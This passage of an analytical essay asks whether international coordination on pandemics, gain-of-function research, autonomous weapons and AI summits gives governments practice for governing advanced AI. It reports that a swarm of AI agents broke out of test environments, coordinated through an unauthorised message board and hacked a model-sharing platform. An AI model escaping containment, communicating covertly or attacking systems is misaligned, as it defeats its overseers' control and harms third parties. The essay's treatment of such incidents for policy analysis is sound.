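These comparisons relied on reported deaths, which also depend on how old a country's population is and how completely it counts its deaths. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the virus kills 5% of the people over 65 whom it infects and 0.1% of everyone else. A country where 20% of people are over 65 will lose 1.08% of those infected, and a country where 4% are over 65 will lose 0.30%. If the younger country also counts only a third of its deaths, the older one's reported death rate will be about eleven times as high, even if both handled the epidemic equally well. High-scoring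 countries tend to be older and to count their deaths more completely.

Ledesma and colleagues corrected for this in 2023 by using excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, and adjusting them for each country's age structure. Across 183 countries in 2020 and 2021, those with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths by this measure. Some of the researchers had worked on the index, so they had an interest in the result, but the correction was clearly needed.

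A 2022 study in *The Lancet* by the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators covered 177 countries up to September 2021. It also tried to correct for poor counting and age, but found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Trust had a much stronger association with lower infection rates. If the link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have prevented about 40% of infections, and doing the same for trust in government would have prevented about 13%.

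The two studies are hard to reconcile completely. The *Lancet* study relied on estimates of infections in countries that did little testing, while Ledesma and colleagues measured deaths more directly. But a high score partly reflects wealth, which buys hospital beds and early vaccines. Together, the studies suggest that plans and laboratories helped somewhat but could not replace people's willingness to follow advice and protect each other. International cooperation on earlier epidemics could do little to build that kind of trust.

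### Places that had faced a coronavirus before

An index measures what a country has prepared, and some countries had prepared without ever facing a dangerous outbreak. Comparing places by their experience is closer to the practice claim. Reported deaths are reasonably reliable for the places below:

| Place | Earlier large coronavirus outbreak | Index score, 2019 | COVID-19 deaths per million people by the end of 2020 |
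|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | SARS | Not scored | 0.3 |
| Singapore | SARS | 58.7 | 5 |
| South Korea | MERS | 70.2 | 18 |
| Hong Kong | SARS | Not scored | 20 |
| Canada | SARS | 75.3 | 410 |
| New Zealand | None | 54.0 | 5 |
| Japan | None | 59.8 | 30 |
| Germany | None | 66.0 | 400 |
| United States | None | 83.5 | 1,050 |
| United Kingdom | None | 77.9 | 1,100 |

Taiwan had set up a national command centre after SARS, and its vice-president was an epidemiologist who had been health minister during that epidemic. It began checking passengers from Wuhan on the day WHO saw the first notice. In South Korea, one traveller with MERS had started a chain of 186 infections in 2015, while officials struggled to test enough people. The country then changed its laws so that it could approve tests in an emergency and trace patients through phone and card records. In January 2020 officials asked companies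 to develop tests for the new virus and approved the first one about a week later.

Other factors may explain part of the success of places that had experience with epidemics. Taiwan and Singapore are islands, and South Korea has no open land border. People in much of East Asia already wore masks when they were ill. Governments near China had more reason to watch Wuhan closely. Japan and New Zealand did about as well, although neither had experienced a large outbreak of SARS or MERS.

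Canada is the most difficult case for the claim that practice helps. SARS killed more than forty people around Toronto, and Canada created a national public health agency in response. Ontario bought a large reserve of masks but then let most of them expire. By the end of 2020, Canada's death rate from COVID-19 was about the same as Germany's. Experience seems to have helped mainly where governments kept paying for what they had built.

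Hong Kong kept the virus out so well for two years that many older residents saw little need for a vaccine. When Omicron arrived in early 2022, most people over 80 were unvaccinated, and about 9,000 people died in three months. The city had learned from SARS to isolate cases and trace contacts, but these measures could not stop a variant that spread so fast.

Taiwan's success is also weak evidence about cooperation between states. China has kept it out of WHO, so Taiwan had to rely mostly on its own laboratories and officials. These places gained largely national capacity from earlier epidemics. That capacity helps with a weakest-link problem, because each country that contains an outbreak protects its neighbours, but it does not show that governments had become better at making or keeping agreements.

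### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Governments began negotiating a pandemic treaty in early 2022 and missed their first deadline in 2024. That year they amended the health regulations to add a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. On 20 May 2025 they adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement, which is legally binding on states that join it. Those states are expected to strengthen surveillance, research and supplies, but the agreement gives WHO no power to order lockdowns or vaccination. The United States had already quit the talks, and it left WHO in January 2026.

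No state can join yet, because the agreement will not open for signature until members adopt an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS). The annex would be an enlarged version of the 2011 influenza framework. Countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would make 20% of their vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO, at least half of that as a donation. After members adopt the annex, the agreement will still need 60 ratifications to take effect.

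Members were supposed to finish the annex by May 2026. *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute* (Reuters, 2026) reports that they extended the talks on 1 May, which cast doubt on when the treaty could take effect. The World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, then gave them another year. *PABS negotiations extended; legal certainty stressed by developing countries* (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that developing countries want manufacturers and laboratories to sign binding contracts when they receive a pathogen or its sequence. After what happened in 2009 and 2021, these countries have good reason to distrust promises to share later.

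In September negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, what a country must do when it finds one, which laboratories and databases should take part, and whom an advisory group should report to. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that delegates described the mood as calm and saw no reason to rush. This fits Fearon's argument that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for a long time.

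After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits (News.at, *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen*, 2026). Members now aim to finish the annex for the Assembly of May 2027, more than seven years after COVID-19 appeared (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). The influenza framework gave the negotiators a template and experienced people, but it covered only one family of viruses. A system for many pathogens could cost companies far more, and the template has not settled who should pay.

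### From gain-of-function research to AI

Some people who worry about AI have drawn a pessimistic conclusion from this history. In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Nate Soares expected the world to coordinate even less on AI than it had on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous. The world had come nowhere near banning that research, even though a pandemic had just killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Soares saw few interests behind the research, because governments often fund the laboratories and only a handful of researchers seemed to want the work. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting catastrophe is more abstract.

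Others saw a ban on gain-of-function research as practice for AI policy. LawrenceC, a commenter on the post, suggested trying for one as a "trial run", partly because a clear win would be valuable in itself. *The case for Doing Something Else (if Alignment is doomed)* quotes a more combative version, apparently by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He invited people who believed in AI policy to win a gain-of-function ban first, so that they would either gain experience or lose their "dangerous optimism" sooner. That post replies that this makes sense only to someone who has already given up on policy, since there is probably no time to solve the easier problem first. One reader defended the comparison, arguing that both campaigns would meet many of the same obstacles.

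The lack of a ban is weaker evidence that governments are incapable of agreeing on one if few people campaigned for it. Soares wrote of "valiant effort", but LawrenceC observed that even in the effective altruist community he was addressing, few of those working on biological risks were focusing on gain-of-function research. Without a campaign, even capable governments may not pass a ban. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that without a serious campaign capable governments would pass a ban 30% of the time and incapable ones 10%. Someone who initially thought it 50% likely that governments are capable should then lower that estimate only to 44% after seeing no ban, compared with 20% in the first section's example of an easy problem.

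Governments may also not have seen COVID-19 as a warning about laboratories. Fabian Schimpf, another commenter, pointed out that officials generally believed the virus had come from animals, which would make the pandemic no argument for a ban. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, answered that governments had also neglected vaccine development, which protects against natural viruses too. He added that the step from a possible laboratory leak to a certain one is much smaller than the step from an early AI accident to a superintelligence. Bensinger's first point is only partly right, because governments quickly paid for COVID-19 vaccines, but money to prepare for the next pandemic did dry up.

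Nuclear weapons are the most direct counterexample. A commenter called Mau guessed that slowing their spread had been much harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because many states had strong reasons to want the bomb. LawrenceC agreed that this was hard but replied that both superpowers wanted to stop the spread and could pressure the smaller states they protected. AI research is also more useful and profitable than most of the weapons that states have failed to ban. Mau answered that the example still shows governments can fail at one task and succeed at a harder one, and that an AI accident might give the United States and China a similar shared interest.

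The nuclear example is good evidence against the claim that failure on gain-of-function research rules out success on AI. It is weaker evidence that states will succeed with AI, because the superpowers restrained other countries while keeping their own weapons, whereas the leading countries in AI would have to restrain themselves.

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, drew a different lesson in 2020. Many people hoped that if AI improved gradually, institutions would learn from early failures, notice warning signs and agree on the danger in time. She pointed out that institutions had all of these chances with COVID-19, but governments failed to generalise from SARS and wasted the weeks of warning they got. She doubted that gradual progress would be much safer than a sudden leap unless more competent institutions existed by the time general AI arrived. Rohin Shah, another researcher,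 replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, which was too slow for a virus but might be fast enough if AI gave several years' warning.

The record of Taiwan and South Korea suggests a narrower version of Krakovna's point. Some governments did apply lessons from SARS and MERS to COVID-19, but most of them had suffered outbreaks at home. Governments that had only seen outbreaks in other countries learned much less. If the same holds for AI, an accident in one country may teach its own government a good deal without changing what other governments do.

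### American rules since May 2025

The United States has since restricted gain-of-function research, which is relevant to Soares's argument. It had already paused funding for some of this work from 2014 to 2017. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order on what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. According to the University of Maine's summary, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, ended support for such projects in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight and suspended the rest. The White House then missed its deadline for a permanent policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

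The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) followed in July. It bars federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, resists treatment or infects new hosts. An independent board must review work that might fall into this category. Scientists who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. Purely computational research is mostly exempt.

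The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026 to issue detailed guidance and research institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review bodies. Potentially dangerous projects at NIH stay paused until NIH has its own requirements in place, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports the American Society for Microbiology's objection that the definitions are broad enough to hold back work on future outbreaks.

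Soares was therefore too pessimistic if he was arguing that no major government would act. But the policy falls far short of the global ban he had in mind. It states that stopping all such work in the United States, including privately funded research, would require new legislation. It only encourages other countries to stop, and the United States has left the organisation where it could most easily have pressed them to do so.

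The reasons for the change also provide little evidence about whether practice helps. Trump and several intelligence agencies had concluded that COVID-19 probably came from a laboratory accident, though the evidence is "far from dispositive", according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*. The arrival of a new president with that belief explains the order better than any improvement in governments' ability to coordinate. Because the policy rests on an executive order, a later president could reverse it without Congress's approval.

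## Autonomous weapons talks as a trial for governing advanced AI

Some campaigners have chosen to work on autonomous weapons partly to prepare for the larger problem of governing AGI, much as Jean Monnet chose coal and steel partly for what might follow. In late 2020 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, described the governance of these weapons as a "dry-run, and precedent, for governance of AGI". UN talks on the weapons began in 2014 and produced their latest decision on 21 November 2026.

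### The dry-run argument

The institute listed several features that autonomous weapons share with AGI. Rivals have reasons to race, even though the race is dangerous for all of them. Governments want secrecy. People struggle to predict what the systems will do and to decide who is responsible when they do harm. The source of danger also shifts from incompetence to competence as the systems improve.

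The institute saw the difficulty of controlling autonomous weapons in combat as a small version of the problem of controlling advanced AI. Commanders want weapons that behave predictably, but an enemy can exploit that predictability. When autonomous weapons fight each other, each side therefore has a reason to make its own less predictable, and the weapons may react too fast for anyone to intervene.

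The institute also thought states could reach an agreement, because the great majority of AI researchers opposed an arms race in these weapons, the public disliked them, and no strong interest group was yet pushing for them. It called autonomous weapons the "easiest possible opportunity for a 'win' in coordination amongst military powers". It mainly wanted to ban weapons that kill people, and worried much less about systems such as a ship's automatic missile defences.

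A treaty would show that hostile governments can agree on which decisions to leave to machines. It would also give officials and armed forces experience of working together on AI. The institute doubted that civilian bodies such as the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, could provide this experience. These bodies tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier, but a dangerous race to AGI would be largely about those questions.

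The institute also wanted a treaty for its own sake. It estimated that small armed drones could kill 100,000 people for about $40 million, far less than the cost of developing a nuclear weapon. A critic thought this exaggerated the danger, because cheap drones fly only short distances and people can go indoors. But if the institute was even partly right, a ban would be worth having whether or not it helped the world govern AGI.

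### Objections at the time

The same critic expected states to agree more easily on civilian AI, supercomputing or internet connectivity than on autonomous weapons, because defence companies could lobby for the weapons and governments would want them for national security. The critic granted that autonomous weapons looked like a fairly easy subject in 2020, but thought agreement would get harder as the weapons became more useful in battle. The institute's side replied that hardly anyone cares about a treaty on internet connectivity, so reaching one would prove little. Both points seem right, which is a problem for the claim that practice helps, because states agree most easily where they have little to lose, and those agreements least resemble one on AGI.

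Another critic doubted that anyone could draw a clear line between autonomous weapons and others. A treaty might require a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve each attack. But someone who presses "confirm" all day without understanding how the software picks targets adds very little control. The critic compared this to forbidding social networks to show fake news, which is hard to define, though easy to demand, and thought campaigners should have a workable proposal before they started. The institute's side answered that experts had come up with many good ideas once they met.

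This critic also saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come from work on science and engineering or from profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. The institute's side agreed that its work would then matter less and the OECD's more, but wanted to prepare for several possibilities. The objection looks stronger in 2026, since the leading AI systems come from companies that sell them mainly to businesses and the public, though armed forces buy them too.

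Finally, a campaign for a weak treaty could do harm by using up governments' goodwill towards international rules on AI. Campaigners who pushed for a bad rule might also lose the trust they would need to seek rules on AGI later. The institute's side saw no reason to think goodwill runs out, and expected each agreement to make the next one easier.

### From informal meetings to a draft text

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Its protocols each cover one type of weapon and bind only the states that join them. In 1995 its members adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. That protocol is the obvious precedent for stopping a new weapon early.

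In 2013 the parties agreed to discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and experts met informally in each of the next three years (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). In December 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which any of them could join. The group agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019, including that people cannot transfer accountability to machines. The 2021 review conference told the group to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022).

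Some governments wanted to go faster. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists fourteen sponsors, most of them Latin American, of a complete draft protocol. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in November 2023 the parties instead asked the group for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording allowed governments to help write a text without conceding that it would bind them. The mandate was the group's first to last three years, and its Dutch chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch, used it to develop what he called a rolling text.

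The group spent 30 days of formal meetings on that text over the three years. By September 2025, 42 countries considered it a sufficient basis for negotiations. According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, that number rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March 2026, after a group of African countries and others joined.

On 4 September 2026 the group adopted its final report by consensus. The fullest account of the report and the conference that followed is 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The group's report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can kill and that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator's intervention. This description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing.

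The report then sets out how states should keep such weapons within the laws of war. They should:

- keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command
- limit the types of target and the scale, duration and area of an operation
- make it possible to switch the weapons off, where feasible
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

Much of this applies existing law to a new weapon. ICRC (2026), a working paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The report contains neither ban, although the second had broad support.

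The group's consensus rule helps explain this. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) included the warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so any government could reopen a paragraph until the last day, and a few did. In a machine transcript of a September preparatory meeting (UN, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*), Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that the final text lacked important paragraphs. Austria still thought the common understanding was no small achievement.

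### 163 votes and a veto

Under the convention's consensus rule, any one party can block a result. That gives Russia and the United States as much power over the talks as all the pro-treaty states combined.

Russia's delegate told the September meeting that existing law fully covers autonomous weapons and that he saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He accepted that humans must control the weapons, but wanted each state to decide how. He also thought it would be counterproductive to discuss the matter in any other forum, an understandable position given that Russia has a veto in the current one.

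In a paper of 4 November, the United States favored a non-binding text, which governments could revise as technology changed and apply without waiting for ratification. It argued that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

China's position is harder to classify. It welcomed the group's report and supports further rules within the convention. Since 2018 it has said it would accept a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly, as systems that nobody can stop once they start, and few armies would want such a weapon.

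On 29 October the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling on the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. About 97% of the states that voted yes or no were in favour, far more than the two-thirds majority that can tighten the ozone treaty's limits. But the Assembly cannot make the convention's parties negotiate, and two of the largest military powers were among the five states that voted against the resolution.

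The American vote counts against the idea that governments become more willing as they practise. In 2023 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on these weapons. The two votes are not a clean comparison, because the 2023 text asked for less, mainly a report on states' views, and a new president took office between the votes. Still, after three more years of talks, the United States was no closer to accepting a treaty.

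### The mandate of 21 November

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished in the early hours of Saturday 21 November. The parties could not even agree on an agenda or rules of procedure. They did endorse the group's September text and, after a night of negotiation, gave it a new mandate. 日本時事新聞 compares that mandate with the main proposals:

| | What the group would produce | When | Meeting days |
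|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| A proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal nature stays open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

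Accounts of this result differed widely. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) presented it as a collapse, and *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) was about as negative. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the result "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026).

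Under the mandate, the group must draw up, by consensus, an instrument that explains how the laws of war apply to these weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. The mandate does not contain the word "negotiate". The group will also consider whether the law needs further development. In its 2028 report, it must recommend a legal form for the instrument, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

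The talks therefore did not "collapse". The 2023 mandate was only for elements of an instrument, whereas the new one is for the instrument itself, and the parties added a permanent member of staff to support the work. But the headline about no binding treaty until 2028 may be too optimistic, because the group must also agree on its recommendation by consensus, and a government that opposed a treaty in November can oppose it again in two years. According to UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*, the UN secretary-general and the president of the ICRC had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026.

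### What thirteen years produced

Governments now have a common description of an autonomous weapon, which they lacked in 2014, a text that Russia, Britain and China all welcomed, and diplomats who know the subject. The chair of the talks, In den Bosch, said the rolling text had helped delegations move from political positions to legal, military and technical questions, and he valued the understanding they had built as well as the report. As chair, he had an interest in presenting the talks favorably, but agreement on the text is some evidence for his view.

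The talks have also sustained a network of campaigners. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, tracks the position of every state. By August 2026, it had counted 66 parties to the convention that were ready to negotiate from the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Jurist reported that during the review conference the coalition counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. These counts are evidence that the campaign has not exhausted governments' goodwill, at least among states that are not leading military powers.

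Very little of this has visibly carried over to AI in general. A treaty on advanced AI could adopt the requirements that people understand a system's likely effects, be able to stop it and answer for what it does. But SIPRI (2025) warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks even with wider discussions of military AI, which are much closer to the talks' subject than AGI is. The diplomats' experience is also mostly in arms control, so if governments treat AGI as a matter of regulating companies, they may send other people to negotiate.

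The lesson of the talks for AGI depends on how easy the problem was. If autonomous weapons were the easiest issue for military powers to agree on, thirteen years without a negotiating mandate would be strong evidence that these powers will not agree on AGI. The critics of 2020 denied that the problem was easy. If they were right, the talks were a less promising dry run than the institute hoped, and their failure is also less reason for pessimism about AGI.

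In 1995, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned blinding laser weapons, which few armies badly wanted. They did so under the same consensus rule that applies to the convention's talks on autonomous weapons. The rule makes agreement harder, but it does not by itself explain why the parties agreed to one ban and not the other.

### Weapons already in use

In 2020, the critic who found the subject fairly easy could still argue that nobody seemed to be publicly developing the cheap killer drones the institute feared. The institute's side cited the Turkish Kargu drone as a counterexample. In 2021, UN investigators reported that Kargu drones in Libya might have attacked retreating fighters without an operator's control. Deen writes that armies have since deployed autonomous weapons, mainly drones, in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars.

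Such reports rarely establish whether a person chose the target. In Ukraine, pilots fly many drones by remote control until the last few hundred metres, when software takes over so that jamming the radio link cannot stop the attack. Because the pilot has chosen the target and the moment, these drones appear to fall outside the September description, and a protocol based on it could leave out many of the drones in this war. The line the critics thought hard to draw has become harder, because a software update might let the same drone choose its own targets.

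War has also changed what governments want. Jamming makes remote control unreliable, so both sides have a strong reason to let drones act alone. An agreement that would have barely affected armies in 2014 might now deprive them of a weapon they depend on. Even if the diplomats have become more skilled, their task has also become harder.

The talks are also slow. If the group recommends a protocol in 2028, governments will still have to adopt and ratify it. Anyone who expects AGI within a few years cannot count on this process to provide practice in time.

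### Would another forum change the lesson?

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could negotiate it outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did. In 1996 the convention's parties tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. Canada invited willing governments to write a ban elsewhere. They finished the text in Oslo in September 1997, under rules that allowed adoption by a two-thirds vote, and 122 states signed it in Ottawa that December. The United States, Russia and China did not join.

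The landmine ban influenced some states that never joined, including the United States, which almost stopped using the mines it covers. But Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since left the treaty because they fear Russia, which kept its mines. A treaty on autonomous weapons could run into this problem sooner. 日本時事新聞 points out that a protocol without China, Russia and North Korea would restrict Japan's weapons but not theirs. The Japanese government argued in 2024 that effective rules need the participation of states with advanced technology.

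A new forum would give middle-sized states and campaigners practice in a different skill, writing a treaty without the great powers, which they have already done for landmines and, in 2008, for cluster bombs. The United States and China, whose restraint matters most for AGI, would gain no practice in accepting limits on themselves.

One of the 2020 critics was unsure whether the landmine treaty had taught anyone anything useful for AGI. The institute's side thought the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which both superpowers joined, was a better model. But the United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, and the treaty had no inspectors, so the Soviet Union was able to expand its programme secretly after joining. Autonomous weapons would be at least as hard to check, because an inspector could not tell from the outside of a drone whether its software waited for a human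 order.

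## AI institutions that exist and those that have been proposed

Governments have also begun to practise on AI itself. Since 2023 they have held four summits, opened about a dozen institutes and set up two UN bodies. None of these can inspect a data centre or stop a company from training a model, and most proposals for governing much more powerful AI would require at least one of these powers.

### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

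Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The summit also led to a regular report on the science of AI risk, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

The Seoul summit of May 2024 was more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish policies that set out which capabilities would make a model too dangerous and what they would do as a model approached them. Twenty-seven governments and the EU said they would identify thresholds beyond which the risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit. China attended but did not sign the governments' statement.

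The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, produced no thresholds. France had renamed it the AI Action Summit and added jobs, culture and public services to the agenda. About 60 countries, including China and India, signed a closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. According to *Architecture Without an Architect?* (Chesterman, 2026), many attendees thought the event resembled a trade show. India's summit in New Delhi in February 2026 focused on how countries could share the benefits of AI. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed its voluntary declaration.

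Over time, then, more governments signed up, but they agreed to less. The change of American president in January 2025 explains some of this, but France had chosen its broader agenda months earlier. Nobody was responsible for following up on the summits, either. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield in September 2024, recommended a permanent secretariat to provide continuity and check whether companies kept their promises. Without one, each new host can drop whatever the last host started.

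### Institutes that test models

The safety institutes have built more lasting skills. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute an initial £100 million, and by the end of 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint tests of one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. That November, ten members, including Kenya, Singapore and the EU, launched an international network of institutes.

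Both governments then dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. The network changed its name too. Testing continued, but partly for rivalry rather than cooperation. In September 2025 the American centre published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese company DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

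By mid-2026 worries about cyberattacks had led the Trump administration to arrange government tests of frontier models before release. Chesterman notes that companies take part voluntarily and that the government keeps its benchmarks classified. Foreign institutes can't adopt these tests because they can't see the benchmarks. China created a counterpart to the institutes in February 2025, but that body does not belong to the network.

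### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN moved more slowly but created bodies with fixed mandates. In September 2024 its members adopted the Global Digital Compact, which called for a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. Resolution 79/325 of August 2025 set the terms for both and limited them to non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It must produce a yearly summary that informs policy without prescribing it, much like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change but on a smaller scale. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that the panel's three-year term began on 12 February 2026. The General Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.

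One of the panel's first outputs was a brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that the brief described a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel thus publicly described a serious failure within about two months, although it had no power to investigate it.

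The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member. Its first session took place over two days in Geneva in July 2026, after months of consultations. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September, in which protecting children was a recurring theme. The second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, where its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings on priority areas. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) points out that including everyone gives the UN its legitimacy but also pulls the result towards the least that all members will accept.

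On 23 September 2026 the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Advocates of practice hope for something close to that drift.

### China's organisation and a divided vote

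China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025 and launched it a year later with 29 signatory countries, by Mills's count. A Chinese-led group of experts explained some of the thinking behind such efforts in the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). They wanted a UN-centred framework that gave developing countries more say, and argued that export controls and "technological blockades" leave less room for cooperation. China is therefore supporting the UN's bodies while building its own organization.

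On 25 November 2026 a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military AI and addresses support for the panel and the Dialogue, neither of which is radical. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States thought the text favoured particular technologies, while Ireland, speaking for the EU, called it an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun. Canada, Australia and New Zealand objected mainly to the procedure. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no guaranteed funding to take part in the second Dialogue.

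China, India and Brazil voted in favour, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the Russian draft, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva. In March 2024, the Assembly had adopted an American resolution on AI without a vote, with more than 120 co-sponsors. The difference probably had more to do with who sponsored each text than with governments becoming less able to agree after two and a half years of UN work on AI. Many European governments would have hesitated over almost any Russian draft in 2026, and several of the objections concerned timing and wording.

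### A line between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, before President Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026. During that visit, they agreed to a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two official texts. They match closely, except that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Both list the next exchange for November.

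Before the summit, US and Chinese economic officials discussed sharing information on AI risks and warning each other early of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. The obvious precedent is the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow, which limited no weapons and was set up after a crisis. A channel is useful only if someone answers and believes what they hear, so using it regularly for minor incidents would be practice for a crisis. Each side would also learn how much the other admits.

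### An inspection agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would copy the IAEA's combination of tasks. It would set safety standards for frontier models, check that companies and countries follow them, and help poorer countries benefit from AI. He expects it to grow in five phases:

1. National institutes test the next generation of models.
2. The network of institutes agrees on ways to share data and test together.
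3. Governments turn the results into common standards at the summits.
4. Someone checks compliance, first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, then remotely.
5. Auditors visit the largest data centres.

By December 2026 governments had done the first, part of the second and very little of the third.

In the fourth phase, an auditor could check chips remotely by sending a cryptographic puzzle to one chosen at random. A chip that is busy with an unreported training run will not answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing about what it was computing. If a company secretly used 10% of its chips, fifty random checks would catch at least one of them 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁵⁰). If it used 1%, the chance would fall to about 39%, though a frontier run needs so many chips that it would be hard to hide in so small a share. The method works only for chips the auditor knows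 about, so an undeclared data centre would escape it, just as Iraq's undeclared buildings escaped the IAEA.

Belfield answers three objections to the comparison with nuclear inspection. The first is that states agreed on the danger of nuclear material but do not agree on the danger of AI. He replies that test results will supply the evidence. That seems too hopeful, because by September 2026 the evidence included an actual break-out by AI agents, and the United States responded in the Security Council by warning against global governance. The second objection is that software is too intangible to inspect. He answers that training it takes enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which is true of the largest runs. The third is that the IAEA has failed, which he thinks is wrong about the agency's record.

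He expects the agency to start without China, because of general hostility, American chip controls and fear of espionage. China's absence would make the agency easier to found, but American and British inspectors would then get their practice by inspecting each other.

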